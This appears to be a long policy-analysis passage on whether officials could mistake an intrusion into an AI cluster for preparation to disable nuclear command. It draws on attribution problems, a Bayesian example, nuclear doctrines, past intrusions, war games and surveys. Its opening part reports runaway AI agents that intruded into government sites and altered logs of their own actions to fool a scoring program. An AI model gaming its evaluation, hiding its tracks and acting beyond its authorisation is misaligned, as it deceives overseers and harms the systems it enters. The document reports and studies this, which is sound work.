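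Signs of secrecy also become harder to interpret. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had made a large effort to alter logs of their own actions. Investigators could mistake that for the work of an intelligence service, but the agents were trying to fool a scoring program.

Lohn expects AI to remove some clues to who was responsible, even when a person did order the operation. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write their code, their code will be harder to tell apart, and either could tell the model to imitate the other. Other clues would remain, such as who owns the computers that the intruder used and what the leaders of the suspected state were saying to one another. AI might help investigators combine these clues faster. Lohn calls his judgements preliminary.

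The usual terms for escalation do not quite fit these cases. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call escalation accidental when a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. A company's runaway agent is closer to this than to inadvertent escalation, which starts with a deliberate act. But with a runaway agent, the state has not acted at all. The victim might still hold the government responsible for failing to control its companies.

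Runaway agents give officials one more harmless explanation for unfamiliar software in a cluster, which could make them less likely to assume it is preparation to disable nuclear command. But they also increase the number of intrusions, and so the chance that engineers will find one during a crisis. A state that had ordered an intrusion could falsely blame it on a runaway agent.

The 2026 cases do not show how leaders would react in such a crisis. The government websites belonged to three allies, the United States, Canada and Australia, and the agents that investigators identified came from American companies. The Associated Press timeline mentions no victim that blamed a rival state. METR and Redwood could also explain what the agents were doing because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. A rival government could try to clear itself by releasing similar records, but that might expose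 what its most advanced models can do, and the other side would still have to decide whether the records were genuine.

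## From a discovered intrusion to fear of a disabling strike

Even if investigators correctly trace the software in the cluster to a rival's intelligence service, officials don't yet have reason to fear a disabling strike. They still need to work out whether the intruder could reach nuclear command, whether the rival intends to disable it, and whether it intends to do so soon. They can learn little about any of these from the intrusion alone.

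### Reach, aim and timing

To show that the intruder could reach nuclear command, engineers would have to find a usable path between the two networks, such as an administrator's account that works on both, or find that missile warning depends on the cluster's results. The most important parts of nuclear command are the hardest to reach. Schneider explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the posts from which leaders would order a launch have few links to other systems. An attacker would probably have to tap cables inside the defender's country or intercept encrypted radio signals, and breaking into a company's AI cluster would be an unlikely first step toward either.

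The centres that process warning data receive information from many more places, so an intruder might get into one through a connected cluster. Even then, falsifying a single sensor's readings would probably achieve little. Schneider expects that software comparing many sensors would detect and discard the false readings.

Officials could not infer the rival's aim from a usable path, because a thief and a saboteur could hold the same password. They would want signs that the intruder was interested in things that matter only to someone planning to disable nuclear command, such as code written for its equipment. They should also look for the same intruder elsewhere. Acton thinks a cyberattack would probably not work equally well against all of a state's command systems, so a rival that wanted to disable them would need several intrusions, probably with different tools. Finding related software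 at a radar station and a military communications company would be much stronger evidence of such a plan than anything inside one cluster.

A cyberattack could probably only delay launch orders, so an attacker would have to follow it quickly with missiles or bombs. Schneider similarly thinks that shutting down a warning centre's power or cooling would help only an attacker ready to use a very short gap. If a strike were imminent, officials should therefore expect to see the rival preparing its bombers, missiles or submarines. New instructions to the hidden software would also be a worrying sign. Months of quiet copying would not suggest that a strike was near, although a state may set up access long before it needs it.

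Premise 4 of the argument depends on the judgement about aim, and premise 5 on the judgement about timing. Reach matters to both, because a rival that cannot get to nuclear command cannot disable it, whatever it wants. In a hurried briefing, officials could easily treat these three judgements as one, and "They are in our military AI" might sound like a statement about aim, timing and reach.

### An example with invented numbers

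Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Analysts start with a prior for each aim the intruder might have, which is the probability they gave that aim before they saw the evidence. They multiply each prior by the chance that an intruder with that aim would leave such evidence, then divide each result by the total for all the aims to get the revised probabilities.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The intruder has one of three possible aims: theft, sabotage of the AI project, or preparation to disable nuclear command. Two pieces of evidence, hidden access and movement, are considered one at a time. "Hidden access" means software that lets the intruder return to the cluster unnoticed, and "movement" means attempts to get from the cluster into military systems.

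| Aim | Prior in peacetime | Prior in a crisis | Chance of leaving hidden access | Chance of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| AI sabotage | 0.099 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Preparation against nuclear command | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If analysts find hidden access in peacetime, they multiply 0.90 by 0.2 to get 0.18 for theft. The same step gives 0.0297 for sabotage and 0.0006 for preparation against nuclear command. The three add up to 0.2103, and dividing 0.0006 by this total gives a probability of about 0.3 per cent that the intruder is targeting nuclear command. The other results follow in the same way.

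| Aim | Hidden access, peacetime | Hidden access, crisis | Movement, peacetime | Movement, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 86% | 57% | 84% | 30% |
| AI sabotage | 14% | 31% | 14% | 16% |
| Preparation against nuclear command | 0.3% | 12% | 2% | 54% |

The intrusion alone doesn't help analysts tell the three aims apart, because all three require one. An intruder preparing against nuclear command is three times as likely as a thief to leave hidden access behind, which helps slightly, and 25 times as likely to move towards military systems, which helps more. Whether there is a crisis matters even more. Before analysts look at any evidence, theft is 900 times as likely as a nuclear aim in peacetime, but only 14 times as likely in a crisis.

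Governments have some reason to suspect an attack on their command systems more readily in a crisis. In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 paper for a study supporting US Strategic Command, Benjamin Bahney and Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory write that American, Russian and Chinese doctrines all call for attacks on command systems in a conventional war. They expect each side to consider a cyberattack on the other's systems early in a crisis, because the public would probably not see it, it need not kill anyone and the attacker might be able to reverse it. But the attacker might want only an advantage in the conventional fight, even if the system also served nuclear forces.

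The results depend heavily on the 5 per cent crisis prior for a nuclear aim. If it were 1 per cent, with the difference added to theft, the probability of a nuclear aim after movement would be about 18 per cent instead of 54. The results also depend on how rarely thieves try to enter military systems. With the original priors, the probability would fall from 54 to about 14 per cent if a thief had a 20 per cent chance of trying, because some intruders test every stolen password.

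The choice of prior should also depend on when the intrusion began. In the invented standoff, now five days old, the software has been copying files since the spring. The rival chose the target in peacetime, so the peacetime prior is a better guide to its original aim. The rival may have given the software a new task since then, so analysts should pay particular attention to anything the software has started doing in the past five days.

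Even with a 54 per cent chance of preparation against nuclear command, the chance of an imminent strike would be lower. If only 1 in 10 such preparations were for use within days, the chance of an attack that soon would be about 5 per cent, and the attack might still fail. Officials who found both hidden access and movement towards military systems could not simply apply both multipliers. The two findings overlap, because an intruder usually needs some lasting access to move towards those systems.

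### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The example leaves out the possibility that a state hacks into a data centre because it plans to bomb it. Two wars in 2026 made this easier to imagine.

On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. The strikes also disrupted power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed operations elsewhere.

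About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as possible military targets. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data centre. Iran did not carry out that threat, but in October its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

Also in October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. People across Russia had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating. The centres housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American processors that Russia cannot easily replace. Days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

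An intruder could help plan such a strike by finding out which building holds the AI processors, which customers use them and how quickly their work could move elsewhere. Such target reconnaissance would be a good explanation if an intruder ignored model weights but copied floor plans, power diagrams and customer lists. Still, the attacks do not show that anyone needs to break into a data centre's computers before striking it. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and an attacker may need little more than an address to hit one with a drone.

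Adding reconnaissance to the invented example as another possible aim would make a nuclear aim less likely. Suppose that in a crisis reconnaissance has a prior probability of 0.10, subtracted from that of theft, and that 30 per cent of intruders with this aim would move towards military systems to learn what the armed forces use. The probability of a nuclear aim after such movement would then fall from 54 to about 34 per cent. Officials would hardly be reassured, since they might now expect a drone attack on the building. But losing the building would not mean losing control of nuclear forces unless nuclear warning or command depended on what was inside.

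The attacks on Yandex also offer a little evidence about how a nuclear-armed state responds to losing AI computing. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack, and Yandex's centres have no known role in nuclear command.

### Declared policies on non-nuclear attacks

Governments sometimes announce which attacks might lead them to use nuclear weapons. These statements are poor predictors of what leaders would do, but they show what governments want rivals to leave alone.

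The most specific American statement dates from 2018, when the Pentagon under President Trump said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*, these included attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the nuclear forces' command and warning systems. The section on Russia in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) again mentions attacks on American nuclear command as a possible strategic attack.

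A cluster that processed missile-warning data would probably count as part of a warning system. A purely commercial cluster might count as civilian infrastructure, but an attack on it would be "strategic" only if the consequences were very serious. Bahney and Péczeli worried that rivals might not believe a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command systems, because the response would be so disproportionate.

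The Biden administration chose vaguer wording. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Pentagon said that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The review's statement of when the United States might use them does not list command systems or infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* refers in similarly general terms to non-nuclear attacks "of a strategic nature". The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

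Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration is conducting a nuclear strategy review instead of a formal posture review. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Correll confirmed in August 2026 that the declared policy would not change. The United States therefore still leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, without promising one. Copying files from an AI cluster would not be such an attack, but officials might believe it was the first stage of one.

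Russia's condition is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. Bahney and Péczeli describe Russia's 2020 policy, which threatened nuclear use if an enemy attacked critical government or military sites of this kind. The version President Putin approved in November 2024 keeps this condition. The Russian term is closer to "action against" such sites than to "armed attack", so it could include a cyber operation. A cluster used to choose targets for conventional missiles would not qualify, but one that Russia's nuclear forces needed in order to retaliate might.

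China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack, even one on nuclear command. Bahney and Péczeli think China has been vague about what it would do if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. They also find that confidence in the promise has led Chinese strategists to pay too little attention to inadvertent escalation. China could still put its forces on alert or move its missiles without breaking the promise.

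North Korea has the broadest conditions for nuclear use of the four. Its 2022 nuclear law, which Schneider quotes, permits a pre-emptive nuclear strike if a fatal attack on "important strategic objects" is "judged to be on the horizon". Another article requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces. "Important strategic objects" could include a military computing centre, and the law allows leaders to act on what they expect, so misreading an intrusion could be especially dangerous. However, North Korea is not known to have a large AI cluster.

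None of the four policies mentions AI clusters, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that states' red lines on AI are unclear, so a rival cannot tell from the policies how leaders would treat an intrusion into a cluster. Under each policy, a cluster would matter mainly for the work it did or the damage its loss would cause.

### Objections and replies

A state that can retaliate after a first strike has much less reason to fear one. The United States is the best example. The Pentagon said in the 2022 review that its nuclear forces could withstand an initial attack. Acton points out that only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is. An intruder therefore could not learn the submarine's location from any file in an AI cluster, or even in nuclear command.

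But a submarine that survives still needs orders, and Bahney and Péczeli write that states have removed many of the backups in their command systems since the Cold War. Acton lists China, Russia, Pakistan and probably North Korea as less confident than the United States. The Arms Control Association argues that American damage-limitation plans make this worse by encouraging Russia or China to launch sooner in a crisis if they believe they are under nuclear attack.

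Those plans may be changing. According to the Arms Control Association, NBC News reported in August 2026 that the current review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". If Chinese leaders believed him, they would have less reason to fear that an American intrusion was preparation for a disabling strike. But they might doubt him, because the same review is expected to recommend more options for limited nuclear war.

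The isolation of launch systems is a stronger objection here than to Acton's original argument, because the intruder starts in a company's data centre rather than in nuclear command. But Acton writes that some nuclear-armed states have not tried to isolate their nuclear command systems.

The systems that order a launch can also be secure while the information used to decide on one is not. Leaders would then worry more about false or missing warnings of an attack than about being unable to launch. This problem is closer to misinterpreted warning than to crisis instability.

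Officials could also check for the military preparations that a disabling strike would require. The Pentagon claimed in 2022 that its many sensors gave it high confidence of detecting an attack. If those sensors showed nothing unusual, an intruder in an AI cluster should worry officials much less.

During a standoff, though, the rival's forces may already be moving for other reasons. Officials might count these movements twice, first as part of the crisis that makes a strike seem more likely, and again as confirmation that the intruder is preparing one. They might also distrust a radar screen that showed no attack if they suspected that hackers had altered it. That suspicion would be reasonable if the radar system relied on the cluster, but not if it had no connection to it.

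The remaining objection is that leaders can wait. Unlike incoming missiles, an intrusion does not force them to decide within minutes, and engineers can disconnect the cluster and keep investigating. The Pentagon said in 2022 that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and that the United States did not depend on launching while under attack.

Waiting is more dangerous for a state that plans to launch before an enemy's missiles land. Bahney and Péczeli reported in 2021 that China was moving towards this posture. If Chinese warning officers depended on an AI cluster, disconnecting it could leave them with less information during a crisis, while leaving it connected would mean trusting a system with an intruder inside. They might still have older methods, and it would usually still make sense to wait before using nuclear weapons. But leaders could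 take precautions while they waited.

### Steps short of nuclear use

Some of the actions in Premise 6 require much less fear than others. A leader would need to be very sure of an attack before ordering a nuclear strike, but a 5 per cent chance of losing the country's missiles within days might be enough to justify moving some of them out of their bases.

A state that expects an attack has good reason to disperse its mobile missiles, because this makes them harder to destroy. Its rival would see only that the missiles had started to move. If the rival had broken into the cluster to steal a model, and did not know that anyone had found its software, it would have no obvious explanation for the movement. Bahney and Péczeli warn that a state may see such a reaction as a sign of new hostile intentions instead of a response to its own actions. The rival might then disperse its own forces.

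A higher alert has similar effects and adds a risk of accidents. Schneider describes crews on alert who suddenly lose a data link or see errors in their aircraft's electronics. They would have little time to decide whether the cause was a fault or the start of an attack.

States worried about hackers may also loosen their control over nuclear weapons. Acton suggests that a state might remove permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that a hacker could use them to block an authorised launch. It might also delegate the power to launch to commanders in case it lost contact with them. If delegation had to work without electronic communications, the state would have to trust a relatively large number of junior officers, some of whom might mistake a local communications failure for an attack. The United States no longer delegates this power. Acton is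 describing peacetime changes driven by a general fear of hacking, and one intrusion into an AI cluster would probably not cause them by itself.

A counter-intrusion would be easier to order. Leaders who wanted to know a rival's plans could tell their intelligence service to break into the rival's networks or make more use of existing access. The most useful target would be the rival's nuclear command system. But if the rival discovered the spying, it would have found an intruder in its nuclear command during a crisis, and all of Acton's original argument would apply. The theft of an AI model could then cause a nuclear scare in the thief's capital, even if the victim had never feared a disabling strike.

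## Evidence from past intrusions, war games and surveys

Governments have found intruders in sensitive networks many times, and declassified files and press interviews show what some officials first thought and what they did next. Researchers have also tested how people respond to hacking in fictional crises. Most of this evidence tests only one or two of the six premises at a time.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

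In February 1998 analysts at a US Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed a pattern of break-ins on unclassified military networks, which officials called Solar Sunrise. The intruders used a flaw in the Solaris operating system that the military had told its administrators two months earlier to fix. The National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified US documents, reports that at least 11 Defense Department systems were known to be affected.

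Iraq was an obvious suspect because it had barred UN weapons inspectors from several sites, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Some of the intruders' traffic also passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned President Clinton, before investigators had found the source, that a genuine cyber war might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it.

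Investigators sought nine court orders to trace the intrusion through American universities and servers on three continents. After three to four weeks, they traced it to a house in Cloverdale, California. The intruders were two 16-year-olds, who had help from a teenager in Israel.

Acton warned that leaders might blame the state they were already confronting, and officials did so here in a real crisis. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an enemy trying to slow the deployment might well have started with the systems the intruders reached. CIA director George Tenet later told the Senate that these were logistics, administration and accounting systems, which hold the data the United States needs to manage its forces and send them abroad.

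But as far as the published record shows, nobody answered the break-ins with force. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) describes officials who had to work out quickly whether the intruders were ordinary hackers or working for Iraq. Meanwhile, investigators quietly steered the intruders towards already compromised machines and fed them worthless files. The government also set up a national centre at the FBI to coordinate such investigations. Waiting was less dangerous than it would be in a nuclear crisis, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not have disarmed the United States.

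### The infection of classified networks, 2008

In October 2008 an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed software inside a classified military network trying to contact its maker. The program, known as Agent.btz, had infected the military's network for secret material and another that carries top secret intelligence. Both were largely cut off from the public internet, and the malware had probably got in on a thumb drive. One of the networks held battle plans for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

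The officials who dealt with Agent.btz could not immediately tell who had written it, why, or how long it had been on military networks, but they decided fairly early how to treat it. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the military's offensive cyber unit proposed ways to disable the malware on networks outside the military, including some in other countries. Senior officials rejected the idea because Agent.btz looked like espionage, not an outright attack, and did not justify such an aggressive response.

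Officials found unexplained software on networks that their commanders were using to fight two wars, and they concluded that it was there to spy. This counts against premise 3, that the state cannot quickly tell theft from preparation to attack, and premise 4, that it infers the worse aim. The officials may have found it easier to judge the software's purpose because it searched for documents to steal and showed no sign of damaging anything.

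Officials took much longer to work out who was responsible, and they never fully agreed. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said in 2010 that a foreign intelligence service had put the code on an infected drive, and many officials suspected Russia. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that some of those who had fought the infection doubted that a foreign spy agency was behind it. Shachtman asked why a spy agency would use such a feeble program. Some former officials told Nakashima that the code might have come from Russian criminals.

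The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, said he had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. His account is another reason to doubt that a state always knows its own systems well enough to rule out a connection. His command, which was responsible for both nuclear forces and military networks, raised the alert level for information security, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives. There is no public sign that the command raised the alert level of nuclear forces. The United States was not in a military crisis with a nuclear-armed rival at the time, so officials had little reason to connect the malware with a coming strike.

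### Volt Typhoon and China's timekeeping centre

In May 2023 Microsoft and US agencies announced that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

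The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning itself for disruptive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. They said that its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, which is close to Buchanan and Cunningham's point about power stations. China denied responsibility, but in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the agencies are right, this was not a case of espionage being mistaken for preparation to attack.

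The American response was limited. With a court's permission, the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of small office and home routers, and the agencies told companies how to look for the intruders. The US government publicly concluded that a nuclear-armed rival was preparing cyberattacks on American soil, yet it took no known nuclear precaution. Officials evidently did not think the preparation meant an attack was close, but they found most of the intrusions in peacetime. If engineers had first found the same access during a blockade of Taiwan, officials might have mistaken five years of preparation for the final stage of a planned attack.

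China has made a similar accusation against the United States. On 19 October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. According to the ministry, starting in March 2022 the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones. The ministry said that the NSA later used stolen log-ins to enter the centre's computers and, from August 2023 to June 2024, deployed 42 hacking tools against its internal network. It also accused the NSA of trying to reach a high-precision timing system and plant the means to disable it. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the accusation, and outsiders cannot check it.

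The timekeeping centre resembles an AI cluster more than a power station does. It is a civilian scientific institution, but communications, power grids and satellite navigation need precise time, and armed forces depend on all three. The ministry said the intruders were preparing sabotage as well as stealing. A government would have to take a similarly pessimistic view to mistake an intrusion into an AI centre for preparation to disable nuclear command. However, the ministry mentioned failures in communications, finance, power, transport and space launches, and did not say that the Americans were targeting nuclear command.

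The announcement came during a trade dispute, more than a year after the last activity it described. The ministry may have chosen the timing and wording for their effect on the public, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders feared when they learned of the intrusion.

### The war games of 2018 to 2020

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview about her recent article, Schneider says that almost all beliefs about nuclear policy rest on theory. Researchers have no large collection of real attacks on nuclear command to study. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by running the same invented crisis with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, business people, academics and students, and 71 per cent were American.

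Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour claimed one of its regions. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt there and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep the region. In the harsher scenario, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams chose from sixteen actions, such as diplomacy, air attack, nuclear alert and nuclear attack, and wrote down their reasons.

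The organisers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a secret way to attack the neighbour's nuclear command, and some learned that the neighbour had one against them. These teams were told that the exploit would probably work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Vulnerable teams were also told that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

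| Briefing | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Nuclear attack, harsher scenario | Teams in harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, own command secure | 41% | 21% | 24 |
| Exploit, own command vulnerable | 38% | 11% | 26 |
| No exploit, own command vulnerable | 28% | 0% | 23 |
| No exploit, own command secure | 28% | 0% | 24 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the harsher one, about eight teams did, all of which had an exploit. Vulnerable teams without an exploit went on nuclear alert no more often than the control group in the milder scenario, and were the least likely of the four groups to do so in the harsher one. Among players on these teams, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the harsher one said the vulnerability had made them more careful with nuclear weapons. One explained that the team doubted whether its nuclear deterrent was real.

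These results are evidence against premise 6 for the most drastic steps. Players who had good reason to fear for their nuclear command mostly became more cautious. But some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to have machines launch them automatically, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team, which also had an exploit, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on nuclear command, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off, so a false alarm among those commanders could start a nuclear war.

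### Why overconfidence is a different danger from fear

The players were much bolder with their own exploits. In the harsher scenario, among teams that had an exploit, 82 per cent of those with a secure command and 92 per cent of those with a vulnerable command used the exploit. More than 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in equally cautious terms, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the neighbour's.

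Teams often combined the exploit with other weapons. In the harsher scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. Many planned to follow the cyberattack with air strikes or special forces raids while the neighbour could not launch. Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in the exploit was more dangerous than fear of being hacked.

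In the argument about AI clusters, the danger comes from the victim of an intrusion, who becomes afraid and takes a dangerous precaution. In the war games, the greater danger came from the intruder, who believed it could safely disarm its rival. Measures that calm a frightened victim would do little to restrain an overconfident attacker. A spy who has only copied files from a company's AI cluster has no control over the other side's nuclear command, and so has little reason to believe that disarming it would be safe.

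Overconfidence could still matter in two ways. First, most teams' behaviour suggests that a rival who really had access to nuclear command would be tempted to use it in a severe crisis, so a defender who found solid evidence of such access would be right to be alarmed. Second, if the defender responded to the intrusion by breaking into the rival's nuclear command, as its intelligence service might suggest, it would gain the kind of access that made the teams bold.

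### How much weight the games can bear

The briefings told vulnerable teams outright that the neighbour could attack their nuclear command. The games therefore started with the first four premises largely in place and tested how people then acted. No team that was merely vulnerable launched a nuclear attack, so leaders who find unexplained software in a company's cluster should be even less likely to launch one.

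However, the games involved too few teams to rule out an uncommon but disastrous reaction. If 1 in 10 vulnerable teams would use nuclear weapons in the harsher scenario, a group of 23 would still include no such team about 9 per cent of the time.

They also did not test every step in premise 6. The list of actions included nuclear alert but had no separate box for dispersing mobile missiles. Each scenario ended after one set of decisions, with no live opponent to notice the alert and respond, so a spiral could not develop. The players came from more than thirty countries, but those listed did not include China or Russia, where Acton expects fears of a disarming strike to be strongest. Schneider and colleagues also gave the two countries in the game equal forces, and a weaker state might react more fearfully to the same news.

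### Surveys of the public

Survey experiments reach more people than war games. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different stories and compare their answers. In 2019 work summarised in *Responding to Uncertainty*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used this method to compare cyberattacks with conventional attacks that did the same damage. They found that the public was less likely to support retaliation after a cyberattack. If leaders share this attitude, they may treat hacking as less provocative than its consequences justify.

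Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that support for retaliatory airstrikes was much higher when a cyberattack killed Americans than when it did only economic harm. By that standard, the theft of a model from an AI cluster should create little demand for force. *Responding to Uncertainty* argues that secrecy matters more than the means of attack or the damage, and that support for retaliation depends on how certain attribution is and when it comes. Attribution is uncertain in the hypothetical standoff, where analysts can say only that the software is "probably" the rival's.

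Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, political scientists who study cyber conflict, asked people to choose a response to an invented crisis. In one experiment with 800 respondents from an online survey platform, described in *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), about 43 per cent of the choices limited escalation. The result seemed to depend on the kind of government respondents imagined they were facing. In later experiments that offered a wide range of responses to a military crisis, people who chose cyber operations did so more often than not to calm the situation.

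All of these surveys concern a cyberattack that has already happened or a cyber operation that the respondent might order. The newer worry is an intrusion that has caused no damage but might come before a nuclear strike. A respondent who opposes bombing a country for hacking a bank might answer differently if they thought the hackers were about to disable the missiles of the respondent's own country.

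Surveys also have weaknesses. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that they are short, that nobody reacts to the respondent's choices, and that people tend to answer according to their ideals rather than how they would behave. Schneider and colleagues compared a virtual version of their game with an identical survey and found that 97.5 per cent of players understood the scenario, compared with 73 per cent of survey respondents. Members of the public also do not make these decisions, although their views may limit what a leader feels able to do.

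### Records of real cyber incidents

Valeriano and Jensen also studied a record of cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, they describe restrained behaviour, with few aggressive attacks aimed at a dramatic result. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote. The Washington Post called the finding on deterrence bad news for American officials who hoped that hacking back would discourage rivals.

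Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from wars in which both sides used cyber operations. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* lists several possible explanations. Cyberattacks usually do little lasting physical damage, and the access they need is hard to create and maintain. They may also arouse less emotion than bombs. Military and civilian systems depend so heavily on one another that states may hold back for fear of harming themselves.

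Lohn agrees that states have mostly responded to cyberattacks with restraint, usually by hacking back and sometimes with arrests or sanctions. The episodes described above fit this pattern, as do the SolarWinds and SharePoint intrusions, which reached the agency responsible for American warheads.

### The Atlantic Council's workshop on military AI

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published in 2026 with the office of NATO's chief scientist, deals with attacks on and by military AI. It draws on expert interviews, a survey of technology trends, invented scenarios and an off-the-record workshop in Washington.

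Workshop participants considered a mass attack by AI-guided drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones' signals, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. They also discussed using a nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. They considered this highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO, even if someone presented it as information warfare.

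The Atlantic Council concludes that military AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely, and that the risk depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. An intrusion that only copies files would cause little physical damage and few, if any, casualties, so most of the danger would depend on what the defender thought the target was.

The workshop ranking is reassuring about whether NATO would choose a nuclear weapon to stop AI-guided drones, but it is weak evidence about whether officials would mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The scenario included an obvious attack, and the ranking reflects what participants thought acceptable for their own side.

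Two other points in the study make a misreading somewhat easier to imagine. The study lists stealing model weights as a way to attack an AI system, alongside corrupting data and destroying hardware, so some military planners may already think of theft as an attack. According to the study, operators will also find it harder to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure as AI systems become more complex.

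### How closely the evidence fits

No known case combines all three elements of the invented standoff: an intrusion into an AI cluster, a suspected link to nuclear command, and an acute crisis between nuclear-armed states.

| Evidence | AI cluster | Link to nuclear command | Acute nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | No | None reported | No, the crisis was with Iraq |
| 2008 infection | No | None reported | No |
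| Volt Typhoon | No | None reported | No |
| Time Service Center claim | No | Possible, through time signals | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Yes | None | No |
| War games of 2018 to 2020 | No | Yes, stated in the briefing | Yes, but invented |
| Atlantic Council workshop | Military AI in general | None stated | No, an invented drone attack |

The real cases are most useful for the early premises. Solar Sunrise supports the idea that officials in a crisis will suspect the rival they are confronting before they have proof. The 2008 infection and Volt Typhoon suggest that American officials can tell spying from pre-positioning, or at least believe they can, and that neither conclusion immediately makes them fear a nuclear strike. All this evidence comes from the United States, apart from one Chinese accusation. Officials in a country that worried more about a disarming strike might be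 less patient.

The war games are the only evidence here on how people behave once they fear for nuclear command. Nothing tests how officials who have found an intruder in an AI cluster would decide whether nuclear command is the real target.

### What the lack of escalation proves

States have broken into one another's networks for decades, sometimes into very sensitive ones, and no known intrusion has led to a nuclear alert or a war. Sceptics argue that if discovering spyware easily frightened governments into dangerous steps, there should be some sign of it by now. They expect an intrusion into a company's AI cluster to be less frightening still, because the cluster is further from nuclear weapons than many past targets.

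Others reply that the record comes from relatively calm years, so it would not show how cyber operations affect a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of these operations depends on the situation between the states involved. In the relative calm since 1991, hacking has often eased tensions because it gives leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same operations might trigger a war.

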